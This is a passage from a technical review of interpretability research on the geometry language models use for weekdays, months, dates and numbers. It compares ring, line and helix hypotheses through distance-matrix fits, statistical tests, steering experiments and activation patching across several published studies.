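A loop that short could easily come from points with no order, so its length needs a baseline. *Context Is King* compares the longest loop with the longest loops found in random points, matched in number and dimension. It uses persistent homology only as confirmation, because seven to twelve points give a sparse barcode, and relies mainly on dRSA and the closure ratio. Persistent homology also doesn't use the labels. A perfect ring of days in alphabetical order would give the same barcode as one in calendar order, so a separate test has to establish the calendar order.

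A helix is topologically a line, but one turn of a shallow helix can still produce a loop once the distance threshold is high enough to link its ends. For ten digits on a flat ring of radius 1, the loop is present at thresholds from 0.62 to 1.90. With a rise of 0.1 per digit, the range is 1.09 to 1.94, and with a rise of 0.2 it is only 1.90 to 2.06.

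## Which shapes have won when they were compared in language models?

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes in eight language models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. A ring won for calendar dates and a logarithmic line won for durations. The line had a large lead, but the ring's lead was too small for the first round of statistical tests to separate it from the next-best shapes.

### Dates, times of day and durations

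Their method, supervised multidimensional scaling, starts from the predicted distances. Each prompt gets a label between 0 and 1, and each shape turns two labels yᵢ and yⱼ into a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ). The method then looks for a linear map W that gives the activations xᵢ those distances, by making this loss small:

Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

Minimising the loss directly is slow, so they split the problem into two steps. They placed the labels in three dimensions so that the distances between them matched the predictions as closely as possible, then used a penalised linear regression to map the activations onto those positions. They applied the map to held-out prompts and computed the stress. They report its negative logarithm, so a higher score is better, and a lead of 0.1 means about 10 per cent less stress.

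The candidate shapes were a plain line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle, a semicircle with logarithmic spacing, a circle with chord distances, a circle with arc distances, and equidistant clusters. The models were Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 2 2B, each with and without instruction tuning, plus the instruction-tuned 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. Each combination of model and task had at most 500 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly. With so few prompts spread over 365 dates, many held-out dates would be missing from the training data, so this is a harder test than holding out prompts about seven weekdays.

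Points with no order can still score moderately well if their average distance is about right, because stress depends on the size of the distances as well as their pattern. As a baseline, the second column below gives the highest score, by calculation, that a normally distributed random scatter would reach. The other columns give the range of scores over seven of the models (all but the 70B one).

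| Shape | Random scatter | Times of day | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.55 | 0.56–0.87 | 1.45–2.40 |
| Semicircle | 0.83 | 0.81–1.17 | 1.71–2.74 |
| Circle | 1.01 | 1.13–1.40 | 1.86–2.86 |

For dates, every score is far above the baseline, and the chord circle came first in all seven models. For times of day, the circle also came first in all seven, with a lead of 0.07 to 0.27 over the best shape that wasn't a ring, but this is weak evidence for a ring of hours. A random scatter would put these three shapes in the same order, and the circle's scores are only a little above what it would get from one. In the shuffled-label control on Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling lowered the circle's score for times only from 1.21 to 0.99.

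For dates, the semicircle came closest to matching the circle's score. The circle scored 0.07 to 0.23 higher, which corresponds to 7 to 20 per cent less stress. The semicircle came close partly because it fits a ring quite well. If the activations formed a perfect flat circle with the dates spread evenly round it, the semicircle would still score about 2.06. It scored higher than that in five of the seven models, so the activations in those models probably contain something besides a flat circle, such as a half-year harmonic, which the fitted map can use to open the ring into a semicircle.

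Durations gave a much clearer result. The logarithmic line beat the next-best shape, the logarithmic semicircle, by 0.42 to 0.91, and beat the plain line by at least 0.73. The main doubt is still that the durations were spaced logarithmically.

For events of the twentieth century, such as the day Pius X became Pope, the semicircle won in all four instruction-tuned models in the bootstrap comparison, beating the straight line by 0.16 to 0.22. This result is consistent with the bent, open curve that other researchers have found in activations for calendar years.

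### Four seasons can fit almost any shape

Equidistant clusters won when the question asked who had acted in a particular season. The season task has four labels, one per season, while the date task has one for each day of the year, so this result doesn't by itself show that the same dates changed from a ring into clusters.

Four points can take any arrangement in three dimensions, so a linear map can turn four well-separated groups of activations into a line, a square or a set of equidistant clusters. In Llama-3.1-8B, several shapes fit the seasons closely. The clusters scored 6.42, the semicircle 6.29, the line 6.13 and the circle 5.98, all of which correspond to stress below 0.3 per cent. These scores are good evidence that the model separates the seasons, but poor evidence of how it arranges them. Tiblias and colleagues make the same point about a task with two labels, warm and cold months,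 where any shape fits.

The circle with arc distances did far worse on the seasons, at 2.8 to 3.0, because no four points can satisfy the distances it requires, whatever the model. Neighbouring seasons must be 1 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. If spring and autumn are 2 apart, summer and winter must both lie exactly halfway between them, so they coincide instead of being 2 apart. The method instead produces a square whose sides are too long, and its score cannot exceed about 2.86 when the seasons are equally common.

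### Why it took 500 rounds

Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of rival shapes are close. They split the prompts into ten parts, held out each part in turn, and repeated the procedure five times, which gave 50 scores per shape. They then used a Friedman test, which ranks the shapes within each run, to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. They used a Nemenyi test to identify which pairs of shapes differed. On most tasks, it found no significant difference between the winner and the shapes in second to fourth place.

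Part of that failure comes from the test's threshold. With seven shapes and 50 runs, the Nemenyi test separates two shapes only if their average ranks differ by at least about 1.27. If one shape came first in all 50 runs and another came second in all 50, their average ranks would differ by 1, so the test could not separate them however large the gap in stress.

They then bootstrapped the prompts 500 times, fitting the shapes to each resample and scoring them on the prompts left out of it. With 500 runs, the required difference fell to about 0.40, and one shape won on every task except the one with warm and cold months.

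All 500 rounds draw on the same prompts. Running 5,000 would lower the threshold to 0.13 without adding any data, so a researcher could make almost any consistent difference significant by running more rounds. The tests show that the circle's lead for dates is consistent across resamples, but not that it is large or would hold if the prompts were worded differently. Tiblias and colleagues suggest more varied data and better measures as alternatives, and also consider that there may be no single best shape.

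### A stated order against the calendar

*Context Is King* tested prompts that replace the normal order of the days with a new one (Wednesday, Monday and so on) and say that the last day leads back to the first. Each prompt then asks a question, such as which day comes two steps after Monday. For each day, the study averaged the last-token activations from three quarters of the way through the network over 36 such questions. It then scored the distances between these averages against two arc matrices, one for the stated order and one for the calendar.

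Both hypotheses are rings, so these scores compare two orders, not two shapes. They are Spearman correlations, averaged over ten shuffled orders:

| Model | Stated order, days | Stated order, months | Calendar order, days | Calendar order, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-4B | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Qwen-9B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-27B | 0.67 | 0.71 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-E2B | 0.60 | 0.59 | −0.06 | 0.23 |
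| Gemma-E4B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-12B | 0.81 | 0.54 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gemma-31B | 0.87 | 0.81 | −0.03 | 0.05 |

The stated order won in 13 of the 14 comparisons. The exception was Qwen-9B, which kept the calendar order for days but not for months. A random order overlaps with the calendar only by chance, so a calendar score near zero means the usual ring has nearly disappeared from these activations. An eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 0.08 for the stated order.

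In the same prompts, Gemma-31B still arranged the days in a ring in calendar order at the token for the day itself. The stated order replaced the calendar order only towards the end of the sentence. A researcher who wants to study the ordinary week should therefore use the day's own token and leave alternative orders out of the prompt.

*Context Is King* did this as a baseline. With no order stated, the calendar ring scored 0.59 in Gemma-31B and 0.77 in Qwen-27B at the day token. Gemma's score is weak evidence for a ring, because a straight line from Monday to Sunday would give the ring a Spearman score of 0.62. The effective dimension was 4.8 in Gemma and 5.0 in Qwen, which doesn't settle the matter either, since a flat ring has 2.0 and the saturating line of the earlier sections has 4.5. A noisy ring could produce both models' results, but an open, bent line could also produce Gemma's.

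### Ring against line, when the prompt sets the order

The study compared a ring directly with a line for orders stated in the prompt. It varied whether the stated order looped back to its start, then subtracted the line's Spearman score from the ring's. With seven days, this difference would be 0.38 for a perfect ring and −0.38 for a perfect line. The study also computed the closure ratio, which is about 1 for a closed ring.

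| What the prompt states | Gemma-31B difference | Gemma-31B closure | Qwen-27B difference | Qwen-27B closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A list only | −0.06 | 2.09 | −0.29 | 1.96 |
| A list, with both ends named together | −0.10 | 2.19 | −0.25 | 1.84 |
| Last position leads to first position | 0.06 | 1.47 | −0.30 | 1.85 |
| Last day leads to first day, by name | 0.16 | 1.09 | −0.08 | 1.36 |

The ring scores highest only in Gemma, where its lead is less than half of what a perfect ring would give. In Qwen, the line scores slightly higher than the ring even when the prompt states that the last item leads back to the first. These figures are averages over only three shuffled orders.

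The study subtracts the mean and then uses cosine distance, which biases the comparison against a line. This makes the line's lead in Qwen more convincing and the ring's small lead in Gemma less so. The change between rows is better evidence than any single row because every row uses the same measure. In Gemma, stating that the two ends are linked closed the loop, but merely naming them together did not.

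The effect was larger for unrelated nouns with no usual order, such as "apple" and "river". In Gemma-31B, adding the link from last to first raised the difference from −0.12 to 0.16 for numbered lists, and from −0.27 to 0.31 when the prompt gave the order as a series of pairs. The value of 0.31 is close to the maximum, which is 0.38 for seven items and 0.32 for twelve.

Changing the prompt could also replace the ring with a different shape. When the prompt described some days as "parents" of others, as in a family tree, the distances between days correlated with their levels in the tree, at 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B.

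*Context Is King* also found that models with higher scores for the stated order tended to name the next item in that order correctly more often. The rank correlation across the eight models was 0.83, compared with 0.93 between the scores and cleaner plotted circles. Larger models tend to do better on all three, so scale alone could produce much of this agreement. The paper therefore presents the agreement as support for the measure, not as a prediction of behaviour within any one model.

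### Fitting a line without a rival ring

Two other studies offer evidence about the line hypothesis but did not fit a ring. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, first trained very small models to say which of two neighbouring items in a hidden order came first. The models generalised to distant pairs, and their vectors for the items lay close to a line in the right order. For 15 items, the correlation between rank and position along the first principal component reached 0.96. The hidden order had two ends by design, so a line was the expected result.

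Singh then gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the ten digits, the twelve months and a set of size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", each on its own. The correlation between an item's place in the list and its position along a principal component was about 0.81 for digits and 0.41 for months, with size words in between. For digits, this was the second component, because the first mostly separated 0 from the other nine. The paper describes digits as the cleanest case, but its closing summary ranks sizes above them.

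Singh takes the low correlation for months, 0.41, as a sign that they form a cycle. That is plausible, but it can't be inferred from this number, because a noisy line could also give 0.41. A perfect ring could give any correlation from 0 to 0.79, depending on the axis's direction, with an average of 0.50 over random directions.

The correlation for digits is no more decisive, because a perfect ring of ten digits could reach 0.80 along the best axis, almost exactly what Singh found. A correlation along one component therefore doesn't show whether the digits form a line or a ring, and the contrast between digits and months could come from the direction of the axes. Scoring the full distances against both matrices would be a better test and need no new data.

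*What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bhatia, Isa and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a linear regression could recover the year from a model's activations. The study used the years 1990 to 2024 in three date formats and five languages, and applied the same idea to months and days of the month. It called the regression's R² "temporal linearity" and used it to explain how well models answered questions about dates. Temporal linearity was the strongest predictor of accuracy in languages with plenty of training text, but the way the tokeniser split the dates mattered more in languages with little.

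A high R² can come from a ring as well as a line. If the months formed a perfect flat ring, a linear regression on its two coordinates would still give an R² of 0.63. A regression on thousands of dimensions could fit the training months perfectly whatever their shape, just as a fitted projection can always produce a ring. Years are a safer case because they don't repeat in a cycle, so we wouldn't expect 2024 to lie next to 1990.

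### Numbers: a jump beats a smooth logarithm

Cacioli compared five matrices for numbers in six language models:

- the plain line;
- the logarithmic line;
- the logarithmic line with a fixed jump added where the number of digits changes;
- the same line with distances multiplied, instead of increased by a fixed amount, across that boundary;
- two groups, with distance 0 within a group and 1 between them.

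The main test used the numbers from 4 to 20. A second used thirteen numbers from 70 to 130, with the boundary at 100. Cacioli checked the scores at each layer with the permutation test, also called the Mantel test. For the boundary at 10, every Mantel test was significant in the layers chosen for the main analysis, so these tests don't show which matrix fits best.

Comparing the matrices with each other is more informative. The matrix with a jump did better than the smooth logarithmic matrix at each of those layers in all six models. The table gives its average lead and best Spearman score.

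| Model | Lead at 10 | Best score at 10 | Lead at 100 | Best score at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.023 | 0.940 | 0.319 | 0.676 |
| Llama-3-8B (base) | 0.032 | 0.956 | 0.305 | 0.619 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.060 | 0.929 | 0.268 | 0.323 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.063 | 0.890 | 0.279 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.035 | 0.832 | 0.162 | 0.404 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.698 | 0.476 | 0.580 |

The leads are much larger at 100, but the winning matrix fits much worse there. In Mistral it never scored above 0.323, so most of the pattern in those distances is unexplained. If the thirteen numbers were evenly spaced, they all end in 0 or 5. A ring of last digits would then put 70 near 80 but far from 75. The five hypotheses included no ring or helix, so the comparison cannot show whether such a ring accounts for the unexplained part.

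The jump is also a strong hypothesis, because its fixed size of 1 is more than the logarithmic distance between any two numbers on the same side of a boundary. The matrix therefore predicts that 9 and 10 are farther apart than 4 and 9. Since Spearman's correlation uses only ranks, much of the matrix's advantage could come from a simple split into two groups. A regression on the actual distances estimates the effect of the boundary more directly. Crossing the boundary at 10 explained an extra 5 to 27 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, after accounting for logarithmic distance.

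The controls support a real effect of the number of digits. In all six models, the smooth logarithm did better around 15 than the version with a jump. That control covers only 11 to 19, where the tens digit never changes, so it couldn't detect a jump at every new ten. A second control, at 150, could detect one, and the version with a jump did better there by only 0.012 to 0.042. For temperatures, a jump at about 22°C, where "cold" becomes "hot", gave no advantage, which suggests that a boundary in meaning isn't enough to produce the effect.

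In five of the six models, a jump that added a constant to the distances fitted better than one that multiplied them. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two versions fitted about equally well.

### Results by concept

The margins from Tiblias and colleagues are differences in the negative logarithm of stress, and the other margins are differences in Spearman correlation, so the two sets are on different scales.

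| Concept | Study and models | Hypotheses compared | Winner | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates in the year | Tiblias and colleagues, 7 models | Seven shapes | Circle | 0.07–0.23 over the semicircle |
| Times of day | Tiblias and colleagues, 7 models | Seven shapes | Circle, with low scores | 0.07–0.27 over the best non-ring |
| Durations | Tiblias and colleagues, 7 models | Seven shapes | Logarithmic line | 0.42–0.91 over the logarithmic semicircle |
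| Days, order set by the prompt | *Context Is King*, 7 models | Ring in stated order, ring in calendar order | Stated order in 6 of 7 | −0.34 to 0.90 |
| Days, loop closed by the prompt | *Context Is King*, Gemma-31B and Qwen-27B | Ring, line | Ring in Gemma, line in Qwen | 0.16 and 0.08 |
| Digits, months, sizes | Singh, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Line only | None | None |
| Years, months, days of the month | Bhatia and colleagues, several models | Line only | None | None |
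| Numbers 4 to 20 | Cacioli, 6 models | Five matrices, no ring | Logarithm with a jump | 0.023–0.087 over the smooth logarithm |
| Numbers 70 to 130 | Cacioli, 6 models | Five matrices, no ring | Logarithm with a jump | 0.162–0.476 over the smooth logarithm |

Single digits have had the least testing. Singh tested all ten, but only for a line, and Cacioli's range starts at 4 and continues past 10. Neither study measured how well a ring of last digits or a helix fits.

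Few studies have compared shapes for hours. *Context Is King* included the twelve hours of a clock face, but mainly to see whether they followed a new order. In Gemma-31B they did, with a score of 0.82 against −0.05 for the usual order. Tiblias and colleagues tested times of day across all 24 hours, but their candidate shapes included only one cycle length. Neither study compared the plain 24-hour ring with a 12-hour ring or a combination of the two.

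Even for the ordinary order of the week, there is no clear comparison between a ring and a line. The ring and line scores in *Context Is King* are for orders set by the prompt, and Tiblias and colleagues used dates, not weekdays. A researcher could fill this gap by computing a centroid for each of the seven days from activations at the weekday token in matched prompts, then comparing the centroids with the two matrices for a ring and a line.

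## Does a winning ring mean that the model computes with a ring?

If a researcher makes this missing comparison and the ring clearly beats the line for the seven days, that would support the claim that the days lie in ring order. It would not by itself establish two stronger claims. One is that the space between neighbouring days has a meaning, so that a point halfway from Monday to Tuesday stands for something like Monday night. The other is that the model uses the ring, for example by moving around it to work out which day comes three days after Friday.

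The score can't support the claim that the ring continues between the days, or the claim that the model uses it. The matrix is built from the seven days, so it includes no points between them. It also describes a single layer, and whether the model uses the ring depends on what later layers do with it. The matrix would be the same if those layers ignored the ring completely.

GPT-2 has the rings but can't do the arithmetic. When Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which day is two days from Monday, it got 8 of 49 right for days and 10 of 144 for months. Random guessing would average 7 and 12.

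### Writing a different day onto the circle

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B did much better on the same questions. Mistral got 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions right, and Llama got 29 and 143. Engels and colleagues could therefore test whether these two models rely on the circle.

They intervened at the token for the starting day or month. They used the circular probe described earlier to find a plane in which the seven days form a ring. They then replaced the activation with the average activation over all prompts, plus the point on the ring for a different day. This removes the original day and encodes the new one only by its position in the plane. If the later layers read the day from that plane, the model should answer as if the prompt had named the new day.

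To measure this, they subtracted the logit of the new correct answer from the logit of the old one, so a more negative difference is better. They did this over 294 interventions for days and 1,584 for months. In the early layers, writing a point on the circle worked almost as well as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than copying the top five principal components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token. The plane that the sparse autoencoder had found without any arithmetic prompts also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, its average difference was −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the probe fitted to the task.

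Engels and colleagues also inserted points that no day occupies, at 100 angles and at distances from the ring's center ranging from zero to twice its radius. They concluded from Mistral's answers that the model encodes the day in the angle.

This is good evidence that later layers use a plane at the weekday token to identify the day named in the prompt, but weaker evidence that the calendar order matters. Suppose each day had its own axis, so that all seven were equally far apart, and a researcher fitted a ring with the days in random order. Writing Monday's point on that ring would give an activation with an inner product of 0.29 with Monday's axis and at most 0.18 with any other. A later layer that picked the closest day would pick Monday, and the intervention would succeed. Repeating the experiment with shuffled rings would show how much the calendar order contributes.

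The intervention also doesn't show how the model gets from "Friday" and "three" to "Monday". Mistral's mistakes are a reason to doubt that it simply rotates around the ring. A full turn brings every day back to itself, so "seven days from Monday" should be easy, but Mistral got all seven questions of this kind wrong. It got eleven of the twelve full-turn questions about months right, though, so its mistakes with days don't rule out rotation.

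### Steering along the curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested points between the days. They asked Llama-3.1-8B similar questions and took the activation at the last token in layer 28 of 32, where the model is about to answer. They averaged these activations for each correct answer and drew a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. Then they steered the model by replacing its activation with chosen points, and recorded how its output changed. Each path from one day to another had 50 points.

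Steering along the curve between two days moved the probability through the days in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Steering in a straight line between the same two days cut across the inside of the ring, and the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours.

The output probabilities also form a loop, because the model gives most of the probability to one day and much of the rest to that day's neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far the steered outputs strayed from this loop. For days, the average was 0.34 when steering along the activation curve and 0.93 when steering along straight lines. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09. They also did the reverse, searching for activations that would produce outputs along the loop. The resulting paths followed the activation curve better than straight lines did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42 for days.

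Their correlation of 0.99 for days, between distances along the activation curve and distances along the output loop, is weaker evidence than it looks. Both curves pass through the same days in the same order, so seven days evenly spaced along each curve would give a correlation of 1. Straight-line distances between the activations are a harder test, and their correlation with distances along the output loop was 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months. If the items were evenly spaced on two perfect rings, these figures would be 0.99 and 0.97. The months are therefore probably some way from an evenly spaced ring in at least one of the two spaces.

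The steering is causal evidence, but only about the model's answer. At layer 28, the curve connects the days the model is about to name, and only a few layers remain to process them. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate the output directly rather than an intermediate step.

### Six plus August is fourteen

*Arithmetic in the Wild* studied the intermediate step in the same model. When asked which month is six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February.

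The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where this happens. This method looks for a small set of directions in which swapping values between two prompts changes the answer in a predicted way. For example, swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give December. At the last token, just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting month worked in 93 per cent of tests and swapping the interval in 98 per cent. Just after the block, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swapping the answer now worked in 85 per cent of tests. Weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=" showed a similar pattern, so the block seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

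If the model computed the answer by rotating around a ring, there should be a ring where it combines the starting month or day with the interval. A circular probe found the starting month or day on a circle at its own token throughout the network. At the last token, however, the probe found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25, several layers after the model had combined the inputs. Engels and colleagues also found the answer's circle late, in layer 25 of Mistral, and it became visible only after they subtracted everything that the starting day and the interval could each explain separately.

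The strongest evidence for addition comes from swapping activations between different tasks. Putting the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a month question tended to make the model answer "February", whatever the question was. At layer 18, such swaps worked at least 40 per cent of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answered comparable questions correctly without a swap.

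The opposite swap, from a month question into a plain sum, made the model output the month question's total in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Questions with totals of 3 and 15 both have the answer March and would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, but they produced different numbers. The model often had the right total even when it named the wrong month, as the swap gave the correct total in 63 per cent of cases for month questions that the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October.

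The totals appear as waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and some longer ones, like the waves in the helix fits for ordinary numbers. The researchers trained probes for these waves on plain addition only, then used them to write new totals into the model's activations on the calendar questions. On average, the answers moved to the intended month, day or hour. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their natural size, and the answers to some prompts, such as "three months after January", hardly changed, so the waves are probably only part of how the model encodes the totals.

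Much of the model's accuracy depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in the block. Setting them to zero cut accuracy from 95 to 24 per cent on plain sums and from 81 to 37 per cent on month questions with intervals of up to a year. Guessing would get 8 per cent of the month questions right, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

The model's mistakes also fit addition better than rotation. On a ring, adding four months to November takes the same rotation as adding four months to January. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by total, counting Monday and January as 1.

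| Total | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| One to two cycles | 68 | 88 | 81 |
| Two to three cycles | 31 | 25 | 18 |

Larger totals also tend to come from longer intervals, which may be harder for other reasons, so the table exaggerates the effect of wrapping round.

The evidence is least consistent for weekdays, which have no agreed numbering. When the researchers swapped weekday totals into plain sums, the results were four too high, as if Monday were 5. Steering with the waves worked best with Saturday as 0. These two numberings give Saturday and Sunday the same last digits but differ for the other five days. The researchers say they don't understand how the model numbers the week. However, removing the 28 neurons cut weekday accuracy from 92 to 41 per cent. They studied only one model and only questions that count forwards, and they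 did not work out how the model turns 14 into February.

None of this contradicts the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the starting day at its own token in the early layers. A model could read the month from a ring at the month's token, convert it to a number, add in base 10 and convert the total back to a month. The model would then use the ring to reach the answer, but it would not do the addition by rotating around the ring.

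### Seven states or a continuous ring

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the arcs between the days are meaningful. They fitted the same kind of closed curve as Wurgaft and colleagues, but steered at the weekday token in layer 2 so that the change could affect nearly the whole network. They used the sentence templates described earlier and measured the effect at the full stop.

Equal steps along the curve hardly changed the output near each day but changed it a lot between days, so the response looked like a staircase. To measure this locally, Gupta and colleagues computed the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each tiny change to the layer 2 activation affects the activation in a late layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small movement along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between days as at the days themselves. The ratio was 6.7 in Mistral 7B and 1.3 in GPT-2 XL.

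Sensitivity to changes in all directions combined was also lowest at the seven days. These low regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. The contrast was much smaller for this combined measure, at 12 per cent in Llama, 30 per cent in Mistral and 1 per cent in GPT-2 XL.

Earlier work found that activations from real text tend to lie where small changes make little difference. By that standard, the seven days look like separate states, and the arcs look like places where activations don't normally occur. Few activations from the matched excerpts of web text described earlier fell on the arcs, either.

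Time of day is the most natural candidate for filling the arcs between days. If the ring represented time continuously, the hours of each day would span a full gap between days, or about 26 degrees on either side of that day's centre. Using prompts such as "It was 7pm on Monday", Gupta and colleagues found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The shifts went in the expected direction, with early hours nearer the previous day and late hours nearer the next. But phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of a similar size.

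They also checked whether the model used these shifts. For prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the weekday's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction outside the ring that separates "late" from "early" changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore represents the time at the weekday token, but mostly outside the ring.

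As prompts made it less clear which of two days was meant, activations moved inwards but stayed close to the spoke of one of the two days. If they had moved along the arc between the days instead, an activation halfway along it for "Sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Wednesday, her flight leaves" would have been at Tuesday. For days two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 of the ring's radius when the prompt specified one day to 0.43 when it gave both days equal weight, while the angle to the nearest spoke hardly changed. With neighbouring days, the activations near the two spokes were too close together to separate cleanly.

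Averaging could hide this result. If half the activations lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at a radius of 0.43, their centroid lies at Tuesday's angle with a radius of 0.27. A distance matrix built from such centroids would include distances to a point between the two days, even though no prompt produced an activation there.

Gupta and colleagues re-examined two pieces of earlier evidence for continuity. Using the questions from Wurgaft and colleagues, they got a smooth response when they steered the answer at layer 28 and a stepwise one when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. A change to the activation near the output affects the probabilities fairly directly, while an early change passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it. A smooth response to steering at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that the model represents days continuously. Gupta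 and colleagues also found shifts for "very early" and "very late" similar to those Engels and colleagues reported, but they consider these too small, and too much like the shifts from unrelated phrases, to show that the model represents time continuously.

They conclude only that the ring's arcs appear to have no meaning of their own, not that the ring is spurious, and they give several caveats. Low sensitivity may not reliably mark where natural activations occur. Part of the pattern comes from the model's scores for the weekday names, although a weaker pattern remained when they excluded those names. The high sensitivity between the days could also depend on their choice of curve through the centroids. There are only seven days, so separate states are less surprising than they would be for colours.

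The same experiments support a causal role for the positions of the days. On the arithmetic questions, steering the weekday token to another day produced the matching answer about 70 per cent of the time up to layer 14. The steering follows a curve through the full centroids, so it changes everything that distinguishes the days on average, including any differences outside the plane of the ring.

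### One question, several matrices

If Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions by base-10 addition, the right predicted matrix depends on the token and the layer:

| Activation | Items to compare | Predicted shape |
|---|---|---|
| Month token | Starting months | Ring of period 12 |
| Last token, just after the feed-forward block of layer 18 | Totals, such as 14 for six months after August | Helix with rings of period 2, 5 and 10 |
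| Last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | Answers | Ring of period 12 |

Using the distance formula for a helix with periods of 2, 5 and 10, a radius of 1 for each ring and an invented slope of 0.1, we get:

| Totals | Answers | Distance on the ring of answers | Distance on the helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | March and April | 0.52 | 2.40 |
| 3 and 13 | March and January | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 and 15 | March and March | 0 | 2.54 |

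The two hypotheses make different predictions about which questions are most alike. On the ring of answers, 3 is closest to 15, because both mean March, while on the helix it is closest to 13, which has the same last digit.

How the researcher groups the prompts matters as much as the matrix. Averaging by answer puts totals of 3, 15 and 27 into one centroid for March, which hides the difference that the test needs. Averaging by starting month is no better, because the waves largely cancel if each month's centroid combines intervals from one to twelve. The ring of period 2 disappears, and the rings of period 5 and 10 shrink to 13 and 16 per cent of their radius. The advance along the helix's axis remains, because December's totals are on average 11 higher than January's. The centroids could then look like a line from January to December, even though the model had used neither a line nor a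 ring of months.

At layer 18, each total should therefore have its own centroid. With twelve months and intervals from one to twenty-four, the totals run from 2 to 36, which gives 35 centroids and 595 pairwise distances. The most useful distances are those for the 23 pairs of totals twelve apart and the 25 pairs ten apart. A ring of answers predicts a distance of 0 for totals twelve apart, and a helix with a gentle slope predicts a small distance for totals ten apart. The smallest and largest totals each come from a single combination of month and interval, so they need several differently worded prompts.
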